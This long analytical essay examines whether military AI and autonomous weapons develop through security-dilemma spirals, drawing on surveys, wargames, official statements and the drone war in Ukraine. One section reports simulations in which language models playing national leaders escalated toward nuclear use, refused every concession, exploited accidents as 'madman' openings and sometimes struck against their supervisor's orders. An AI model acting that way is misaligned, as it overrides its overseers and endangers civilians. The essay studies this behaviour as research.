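If nobody switched from support to opposition, 14 people in every 100 wanted the weapons only if another country built them first, and 39 wanted them anyway. Nearly three-quarters of the support in the second row would then fail the third test. But the first question did not rule out rivals, and in the same research 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within two decades. Many of the 39 may already have had a rival in mind, so 14 in 100 is probably too low an estimate of how many people rivalry influenced.

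*AI on the Battlefield?* tested the same motive in a survey experiment with 2,500 people in the United States. Support for lethal autonomous weapons increased when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The study concludes that security concerns can override opposition to such weapons. The effect of allies fits that conclusion poorly, because Americans have little reason to fear a British or Japanese programme. Respondents may have taken an ally's programme as a sign that the weapons work, or that respectable countries find them acceptable. The same inferences could explain part of the reaction to rivals.

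The experiment also bears on the fifth test. Competition from other countries made respondents keener to build but did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A security seeker in the stag hunt would behave the same way. However, a greedy actor may also accept a limit, and favouring cooperation in a survey is easier than letting foreign inspectors into an arms factory.

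Public support for developing AI-controlled weapons depends largely on what "developing" means. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults. Only 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy such weapons, while 49 per cent preferred to research them without deploying them. But 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it. That statement included reasons for developing the weapons, which probably increased agreement.

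A government that followed the majority's wishes and researched autonomous weapons without deploying them would look to its neighbours much like one preparing to deploy, because outsiders cannot see the weapons' software. The same policy might be a cautious compromise for a weapon that takes years to build.

### Fear and other reasons for support

Attitudes other than fear of rivals also predict support for military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Across the six uses, the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by a hawkish attitude to foreign policy. Neither is the same as fear, although fear can make a person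 hawkish.

Two other results fit the security dilemma better. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents regard military AI as a strategic necessity despite its risks. Such a person might prefer that nobody had it but not trust the other side to go without. These results are correlations, though, and the survey did not vary what people knew about a rival's weapons. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, so support for military AI in general is a poor guide to support for autonomous weapons.

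The identity of the enemy may matter less than the theory implies. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons did not differ significantly between respondents told that the opponent was a terrorist group and those told it was an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets did change support significantly. But the experiment concerned the use of weapons in a conflict that had already begun, when a government may want the same weapon against either enemy. Fear of an aggressive state could still matter more when a government decides what to build in peacetime.

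Other experiments vary the weapon instead of the rival. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, examined how a system's level of autonomy affects support for using force, trust in the system and blame when a mistake kills civilians. An experiment with senior American officers tested which features of an AI system made them trust it in strategic decisions, but an officer might distrust a system and still want it because a rival has one.

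Evidence about officials would be more useful than evidence about the public, because officials choose the weapons and see intelligence about rivals. Survey respondents also don't face the trade-offs that governments do. A person who supports autonomous weapons in a poll does not have to give up a hospital or a fighter squadron to pay for them. The surveys are better evidence of what the public would tolerate than of why governments build these weapons.

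### Machine speed and missing crews

In a wargame, people act as commanders for a day or two and have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, used one to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might affect a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Altmann and Sauer had feared this kind of escalation, which would leave both sides less safe. But the players already had the weapons when the game began, so the game could not show whether either side would have bought them without a rival.

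The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve and commitment. A commander who lets machines fire by themselves gives up some ability to back down, so the opponent may take the threat more seriously. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that found automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. A government could want autonomy to make its threats more convincing even if its rival kept people in control of everything, so this motive fails the third test. The signal would also be hard to send outside a game, because a rival cannot see a software setting.

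According to the RAND report, crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attack on a crewed ship kills people, so the country that owns the ship will find it harder to ignore. By the same logic, losing a drone should cause less escalation. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by giving national security professionals crises that differed in whether the opponent shot down a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint.

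Lin-Greenberg's result supports the view that taking people out of danger can calm a crisis after an incident. But drones may not make crises rarer, because governments may risk them more readily. Suppose that governments retaliate after 30 per cent of losses of crewed aircraft but only 10 per cent of losses of drones. If they lose four drones where they would have lost one crewed aircraft, they will retaliate 0.4 times on average instead of 0.3.

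The RAND and Lin-Greenberg results are compatible because the games removed people from different roles. Lin-Greenberg took the crew out of the aircraft but left people to decide how to respond. In the RAND game, machines made some of the decisions. A remotely piloted drone may therefore have the calming effect without the dangerous speed, while an autonomous one could have both. When an autonomous drone shoots first, its victim also has to guess whether anyone ordered the attack.

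Such games are slow and expensive, and a few of them cannot separate the effect of a weapon from that of the players' personalities. The RAND report calls its work exploratory. It expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, but recommends further games to examine this.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models cost less than human players, so researchers can use them to run the same crisis hundreds of times. Researchers also study the models themselves because armed forces are starting to use them for analysis and advice. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of eight invented countries. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the leaders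 chose actions such as trade agreements, messages, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model worked out the consequences. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat.

All five models escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare, but some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that all the models were prone to arms-racing and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also summarizes the study, but attributes arms-race dynamics to only some of the models.

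This simulation comes closer than the others here to testing whether states arm because their rivals do. The models escalated even from a neutral start, when no country had attacked. That could suggest a spiral of precautions, but the same model played all eight countries. If it tended to build up regardless of what the others did, all eight arsenals would grow together without a spiral, as Richardson's equations allow. Holding one country's arsenal down would show whether the other seven were reacting to it.

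The models of 2024 are now obsolete, but newer models still tend to escalate, even those that reason better. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. In some simulations, a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

Kenneth Payne's 2026 study had even newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

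| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents. Gemini chose strategic war deliberately in one game. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

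Payne compares the models' written reasoning with Jervis's work on misperception. In one game Claude's reasoning described "a classic security dilemma spiral", in which each side mistook defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and Claude de-escalated. In another it described an extremely dangerous spiral but then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would encourage every rival worldwide. Its stated reason was reputation, not fear of being attacked. These passages are weak evidence about how conflicts work, because the models' training data very probably includes a good deal of writing on the security dilemma.

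Only the side that had an accident knew it was unintentional, so its opponent faced the same uncertainty as a state that sees its neighbour arm. A security-seeking state would want to explain the accident, but some of the models treated it as an opportunity. In its reasoning, for example, GPT-5.2 described one accident as a "madman" window, because the opponent might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

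The game's design encouraged this. Every contest had a winner, usually by knockout, so the rules left little room for both sides to end up safe. The prompts also supplied motives. Payne reports that models in every game about a shift in power reasoned that they should act before the opportunity passed, but the scenario described the rising power's opportunity as one that might not come again. Since both sides began with nuclear weapons, the games tested whether rivals would use their arsenals, not whether they would build them.

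With only 21 games, chance is also a concern. Excluding games against itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, all six wins would fall in the deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so its stakes could have caused some of the change.

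### Building, escalating and accepting limits

Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, built a benchmark that separates questions the earlier simulations combined. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. Some concern how far a state should escalate in a crisis, and others concern whether it should pursue nuclear weapons, stop another state from getting them or cooperate with an arms control agreement. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

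In simulated crises, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. But when asked whether a state without nuclear weapons should pursue them, every model, including GLM-4.7, advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

The benchmark did not compare otherwise identical scenarios with and without a rival's programme, so the near-unanimous advice not to build doesn't show that rivals have no influence. The advice may also reflect the long campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons, which would have appeared in the models' training data. No non-proliferation treaty covers autonomous weapons, so the same models might recommend building them much more often.

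The arms control questions are relevant to the fifth test. GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 69 per cent, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56 per cent. The models could only choose between cooperating and not cooperating, which may have raised the refusal rates. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A government that would disarm only if it could check on its rival would also have had no suitable answer in the original format, so its refusal would not show whether it was greedy.

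Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to experts, so none of these figures has a human baseline. They mention a finding by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If so, researchers who use models in place of people may overestimate how readily a crisis would escalate.

The models' answers also depend heavily on chance and wording. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States in the same situations. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. When added sentences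 described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, but five of the eight models showed no significant change.

Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a crisis between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and had the models decide only the last, so that only the language varied. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. An army that tested a model with one wording and consulted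 it with another in a real crisis could receive very different advice from what it saw in testing.

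## Why governments say they build autonomous weapons

Officials give their reasons for building autonomous weapons in speeches, budget hearings, directives and doctrine. These statements offer evidence on the first three tests for a spiral: whether a government is reacting to a rival, whether fear is its motive, and whether it would forgo the build-up without that rival.

Officials have good reason to cite a rival whenever they ask for money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fear of a rival is the main motive for half of all drone programmes, and that officials cite a rival in 95 per cent of these and in 80 per cent of the rest. Hearing an official cite a rival then raises the chance that fear is the main motive only from 50 to 54 per cent. People who write for colleagues have less to gain from making a rival sound alarming. If they mention one in 60 per cent of the programmes motivated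 mainly by fear and 20 per cent of the others, a mention raises the chance to 75 per cent. An unpublished manual can therefore be better evidence of motive than many speeches. A programme that continues after officials change their stated reason for it also provides evidence about their motives.

### The Third Offset

In 2014 the US Department of Defense began its Third Offset strategy, which aimed to use AI and robotics to keep American forces ahead of all others. "Offsetting" an opponent means making up for its larger numbers with better technology. The first offset, in the 1950s, relied on battlefield nuclear weapons, and the second, from the 1970s, relied on guided weapons.

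Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, gave the fullest public case for the third. He argued that Russia and China were spending heavily to match American guided missiles, so the United States could no longer assume its forces could cross an ocean and fight their way into a region. He added that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, and quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, who thought a fully robotic unit that could fight independently might be possible in the near future. Officials were still making the same case a year later, when USNI News (2016) summed up the strategy's driving idea as a belief that armed forces that did not change were losing to "pacing competitors" like Russia and China.

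The speech therefore seems to pass the first test, but Work also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals' robots. He said private companies were driving progress in AI, so everyone would have it. He cited a bank's advice that businesses should adopt it early, and said the same applied to armed forces. Machines could reduce the number of people in a cockpit and go first through a breach in enemy defences. Defence budgets were also low, and Work noted that earlier periods of military innovation had come under similar conditions.

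Jamming was another reason. In eastern Ukraine, Russian units had brought down Ukrainian drones by jamming satellite navigation signals. In response to this jamming, rather than to Russian autonomous weapons, the Pentagon was modifying one of its guided bombs to work without GPS and developing semi-autonomous weapons that could withstand electronic attack.

The result of the third test therefore depends on what the rival gives up. Most of Work's case would still have held if Russia and China had renounced autonomous weapons but kept their missiles and jammers, and much less of it would have held if they had given those up too. A government can be in a spiral with its rival and still have little interest in a ban that covers only autonomous weapons.

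Work's history of the earlier offsets describes a longer spiral of this kind. In 1977 the United States demonstrated a system of guided weapons called Assault Breaker, which alarmed Soviet planners. American forces then dominated guided warfare for 25 years. When Russia and China began to catch up, the Pentagon turned to AI. The weapon changed at each step, so a researcher who counted only one kind of weapon would miss the connection.

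It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon was afraid or ambitious. Work said it planned against other countries' capabilities, "not necessarily intentions". Planning this way can lead two security seekers to arm against each other. He described the whole effort as deterrence, but he also wanted a lasting technological lead and did not mind if others tried to copy it: "If people are chasing our exhaust, that's okay with me." A greedy state would want such a lead, but so might a security seeker with allies to defend across an ocean.

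Work's beliefs about authoritarian governments may have added to the fear. He hypothesized that they would prefer fully automated weapons because they distrust their own people, and based this on how the Soviet Union had planned its guided-weapon systems. A planner who accepts this hypothesis will expect China to automate its weapons no matter what it does or promises, and will start with a low estimate of *p*, the chance that the rival holds back.

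### Rules against accidents

The Pentagon adopted its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, before the Third Offset began. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, comments on the current version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. One of the main stated purposes of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to prevent failures that could make a weapon attack an unintended target, and its statement of policy does not mention any rival.

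The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks can skip this review if an operator supervises them and they target only objects. The ships' guns that Altmann and Sauer called "automatic" would generally qualify.

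When the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023, it gave three reasons: advances in technology, changes in its own organisation and changes in the security environment. Only the last could refer to a rival. According to the announcement, carried by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the core of the policy stayed the same. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it mainly clarified the approval process and added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, but agreed that the policy had not changed radically.

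The directive's record is better evidence of motives than its text. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked about this in January 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. Some reviews may have been secret, and exempt weapons did not need one. Even so, if the armed forces had badly wanted autonomous weapons for attack, someone would probably have applied for approval in seven years and word would have got out. Work was warning about Russian and Chinese robots during that period, but American purchases apparently reflected less concern than officials' speeches did.

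### Replicator and China's numbers

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the revised directive seven months earlier, announced Replicator, a programme to supply several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States would counter it "with mass of our own", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) gave the same aim for the programme's first round. The chairman who opened a House Armed Services Committee hearing that October also repeated this aim, though he wanted to know what Replicator was and whether it could work.

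American officials have not cited a rival so directly for any other programme, but Hicks was responding to the size of China's fleet and missile force, not to its drones. A Chinese promise to build no autonomous weapons would not alone have weakened her argument, but a large cut in ships and missiles would have.

Hicks presented the purpose as defensive, saying in an account published by the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, that such systems could help "a determined defender" stop a larger aggressor. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that analysts saw the plan as significant for a possible conflict in the Taiwan Strait, where large numbers of cheap drones could put pressure on China. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it would see a drone that protects the island by sinking landing craft as an obstacle to its claim.

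Hicks also gave reasons that would apply without China. She said drones would put fewer people in the line of fire, and factories could build and upgrade them faster than large ships. She wanted to change the Pentagon's culture as well. A later article by the Department of War quotes her as saying the programme was about showing "ourselves — and our adversaries" that the department could move fast. She said it would have taken most of a decade to get such equipment to troops under the old system.

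After leaving office, Hicks gave the domestic purpose more prominence. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' history of the programme. Its publisher, Harvard's Belfer Center, introduces it by saying that Replicator "was never just about buying drones", and offers its lessons to officials who want to reform other parts of government. Hicks no longer had a budget to win in 2026, so this history is better evidence than her speeches, though she did have a reputation to protect. The two accounts are compatible. Officials may have wanted for years to buy equipment faster, and the rivalry with China may have given them the argument they needed. If so, the rivalry explains the programme's timing and size better than it explains the wish for reform.

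### The reasons change and the programme grows

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) later absorbed Replicator. The Trump administration requested nearly $54 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, up from $226 million. Some of the increase may be existing spending moved under DAWG, since an official quoted in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* said the request brings all uncrewed programmes together.

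By May 2026, officials were citing a wider range of threats. At a Senate hearing that month, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". He cited adversaries' new capabilities and lessons from fighting Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He wanted machines that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, worried that the armed forces were combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen.

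The American military command for Latin America has set up its own drone organisation to work with the DAWG. The command's spokesman told Task & Purpose that the organisation's tasks included regional cooperation, responding to regional threats and fighting "narcoterrorism". Fighting drug traffickers, like fighting insurgents, fails the third test.

New institutions followed the funding. In June 2026 senators proposed a new command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In July the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, put uncrewed systems under a single manager (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027. The remarks quoted in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) refer to the lessons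 of Ukraine and the need to adapt quickly. Hegseth also spoke of military dominance "for decades to come", which is more than a state seeking only security strictly needs. A command with its own general, career paths and suppliers will have reasons to want autonomous weapons regardless of what rivals do.

Over 11 years, American officials justified uncrewed and autonomous weapons by citing Russian and Chinese missiles, the size of China's forces, and what they had seen in Ukraine and Iran. All these dangers were real, but the programme grew as the emphasis moved from one to another, which suggests that its supporters would have found it useful against almost any enemy.

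The best evidence of a spiral is an unpublished Pentagon doctrine, approved in April 2026, on how American forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes its statement that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine describes people as initiating actions now, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor.

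The doctrine, which was not a request for money, treats full autonomy as something that others may force on the United States, and it acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A government in the stag hunt at machine speed would reason this way, because it would rather keep people in control but doubts that its rivals will. Publicly, however, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true because the doctrine concerns the future, but a Chinese planner who read them together would probably prepare for the United States to adopt full autonomy.

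### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese strategists write of "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used in everything from intelligence and command to weapons. They see it as the successor to "informationised" warfare, which depends on networks and data. Xi Jinping called for faster progress towards intelligentised warfare at the 2017 Communist Party congress. The government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

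In the white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of using new technology to pursue "absolute military superiority" and warned that China's forces risked falling a technological generation behind. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reports that Chinese strategists had followed the Third Offset closely and worried about being left behind. Work had cited Chinese robotics to promote the Third Offset, and within about two years Chinese officers were citing the Third Offset as a reason for China to develop robotics.

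Each side also drew on examples from civilian technology. Work spoke of chess computers. Kania found that Chinese officers were very interested in AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, because it suggested that AI might outdo people at strategy. Officers might have drawn the same conclusion from that match even if their country had no enemies.

Saalman (2019) supports a security dilemma more directly, arguing in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that a "traditional security dilemma" has pushed countries that suspect they are lagging to adopt military AI. She thinks China's interest in drone swarms suggests it fears that fast and precise American weapons could destroy its command posts, and perhaps its nuclear arsenal, before it could respond. This fits Horowitz's argument that governments take more risks with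 automation when they doubt their ability to retaliate.

China's motive is inferred from what it was developing. Swarms that could help China survive an American strike could also help it invade Taiwan. Beijing would call an invasion the recovery of its own territory and Taipei would call it conquest, so they would disagree about whether China was motivated by fear or greed.

Xi's timetable also suggests that China is not simply reacting to the United States. He wants China to have "world-class" armed forces by the middle of the century, a goal that would stand even if the Pentagon slowed down. The goal is partly about status, though China can only judge whether its forces are world-class by comparing them with others, above all American ones. Saalman found a similar mix of motives elsewhere in East Asia, where some governments feared a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and others hoped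 AI would help a weaker state make up for limited conventional strength.

Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that some Chinese officials and scholars feared an AI arms race and thought uncrewed weapons might make misjudgement and unintended escalation more likely. They were speaking to an American, though, and a country that is behind gives up little by calling for restraint. Allen also quoted an executive at a Chinese state arms company who expected that no people would fight on future battlefields and did not seem troubled by this.

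Articles that Chinese defence experts write for each other are more persuasive. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of them for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts doubted that China had the data, sensors and networks it needed, or that its commanders could trust the results. Someone promoting military AI would not dwell on such faults, though someone seeking a research grant might. The American officials who wrote Directive 3000.09 had similar doubts, which suggests that people in both countries weigh their fear of the other side's AI against fear of their own.

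Outsiders know far less about Chinese decisions than about American ones. No legislature questions Chinese generals in public about why they want a weapon, and the white paper was written partly for foreign readers. There is good evidence that China reacts to the United States, but any estimate of how much China would have built without an American programme is closer to guesswork.

### The two Koreas

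South Korea's best-known autonomous weapon is meant to help with a shortage of soldiers. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that uses cameras and software to detect intruders, and in 2010 the army began testing it in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Accounts differ on whether it could fire without an operator's permission. Its promoters said it would relieve soldiers of long, dull watches and would not tire. The shortage has since become serious. The armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to 450,000, largely because fewer young men reached conscription age.

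The gun passes the third test if the rival gives up its whole army, because the border would need no guards if North Korea were not a threat. But the North had no robot sentries for the South to match. South Korea guards the border because it fears the North, but its choice of a machine over a conscript has more to do with birth rates. A fixed gun cannot be used to invade, so it gives the North little reason to respond.

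Another South Korean firm, DoDAAM, found that its customers wanted less autonomy than it offered. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the first version of its Super aEgis II sentry gun could fire by itself, but every customer asked for safeguards because they were afraid it would make a mistake. The company then required an operator to unlock the gun. These customers declined autonomous firing, which a spiral is supposed to push buyers to adopt.

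North Korea says its weapons are a response to the United States and South Korea. In December 2025 Kim Jong Un inspected a nuclear submarine under construction and reviewed research on new undersea weapons. Ean Libya's *North Korea Tests New Anti-Aircraft Missiles* reports that he called the South's plan to build nuclear submarines with American help a threat the North had to counter. In October 2026 North Korea tested the Zam-2.0, a high-speed torpedo that it said used AI to detect targets and guide itself. Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system* quotes a South Korean professor, Lim Eul-chul, who thought AI might help a torpedo tell real ships from the decoys that American and South Korean forces use.

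The North's state news agency also said the torpedo had gone through more than 180 rounds of testing over five years. If so, work on it began around 2021, some four years before President Trump approved the South's submarine plan in October 2025. The plan may have sped up the torpedo's development, but it cannot have prompted it. American submarines and decoys had been in the area for much longer, so the torpedo could still be a reaction to them.

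Prestige probably mattered as well. In the weeks before the test, the North claimed to have launched a hypersonic missile that used AI, the South tested its own hypersonic weapon, and the North mocked the South's test as a failure. Another South Korean scholar, Yang Moo-jin, thought that Pyongyang wanted to look ahead of Seoul in the arms race before a possible meeting between Kim and Trump. A government that wants to look ahead of its rival gains from claiming that a weapon uses AI, even if the software does very little.

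Nobody outside North Korea has confirmed what the Zam-2.0's software does. Homing torpedoes have followed their targets by sound for decades. If a crew picks the ship and the software only ignores decoys on the way, the Zam-2.0 is not an autonomous weapon. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) dates the AI claim to November, when North Korea tested another high-speed torpedo. But The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026) notes that the state agency gave no specifications for the torpedo tested in November.

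### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan each had other uses for drones before they launched large numbers of them at each other. India began buying Israeli surveillance drones in the 1990s. It later bought the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition that acts as an autonomous weapon when it searches for an enemy radar and dives on it without further orders. In October 2024 India agreed to buy 31 large American drones, nearly half of them for its navy, which watches Chinese ships in the Indian Ocean. Pakistan had asked the United States for armed drones to use against militants. When Washington refused, Pakistan developed its own, which closely resembled a Chinese model, and first used it in combat in 2015, against militants near the Afghan border.

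India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India sent Harop drones against Pakistani air defences. It said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night, many of them apparently to test how India's defences would respond.

Orders rose quickly afterwards. Reuters reported later that month that an Indian industry group expected the country to spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times as much as before the fighting. Pakistan's air force also wanted more drones, partly to avoid risking its most expensive aircraft. By July the Indian government was planning subsidies for drone manufacturers, which would also reduce their dependence on Chinese parts.

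This comes closer than anything in the American or Chinese record to testing whether governments buy weapons in reaction to a rival, because a sudden event separates the earlier purchases from the later ones. If the industry group was right and spending trebled, about a third of the new total would have happened anyway and up to two-thirds was a response to the fighting. But drone makers have an interest in high forecasts. Both armies also learned from the fighting what drones could do, and a country that had only watched might have bought more for that reason. Drones can also spare costly aircraft, which is a reason to buy them against any enemy that can shoot aircraft down.

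China complicates the third test for India. If Pakistan gave up its drones, India would still want its own for the Himalayan border and the Indian Ocean. But a drone India buys to watch Chinese ships can also fly over the Arabian Sea, so Pakistan has to plan for it.

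## The war in Ukraine as an observed weapons competition

India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days, before either could counter the other's drones. Russia and Ukraine have been fighting a full-scale war since February 2022, which has given each side time to develop countermeasures against the other's drones and then to find ways around the other's countermeasures. Outsiders can date many of these steps because specialists take captured drones apart and publish what they find. Most of these specialists are Ukrainian, however, and Ukraine has a motive to make Russian weapons sound alarming: it wants foreign help and tighter export controls.

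### From radio links to onboard guidance

Early in the war, pilots steered most small attack drones by radio, watching video from an onboard camera. These drones need the radio link until impact, so a jammer that drowns out the signal can make them miss. Russian units had jammed Ukrainian drones in eastern Ukraine by 2015, and after 2022 both armies jammed on a far larger scale.

Some drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Russian units were using such drones by 2024. The cable keeps the pilot in control, but it adds weight, leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

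Another way is to let software fly the last stretch. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, first appeared at the front in May 2024. Its operator marks a target on the screen, and software tracks the marked shape and steers towards it even if the link fails. The software follows contrast and movement, and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. A person still selects the target, so a Molniya of this kind is not an autonomous weapon. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, an older drone that costs around $50,000.

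Once a drone no longer needs its link, the defender has to stop it some other way. Ukraine turned to interceptors, small drones that chase other drones and destroy them in the air. Adevărul's *Dronă rară de recunoaștere a Rusiei, dotată cu inteligență artificială, doborâtă*, a Romanian news report, mentions more than 300 confirmed interceptions in December 2025. It also describes an interceptor costing about $1,100 that brought down a Russian reconnaissance drone worth about $200,000.

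Ukraine therefore paid about half a cent for each dollar that Russia lost. But the same interceptor costs more than three times as much as the simplest Molniya, which CSIS prices at about $300. By Jervis's reasoning, reactions shrink over time when a dollar of attack costs half a cent to offset, but keep growing when it costs more than three dollars. Comparing prices leaves out the damage the Molniya would have done, so the interceptor may still be worth its price.

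Russia later fielded other cheap drones that resist jamming, including the Chernika. Ukrainian units also shot one down with an interceptor, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian Chernika drone shot down over Zaporizhia for first time*.

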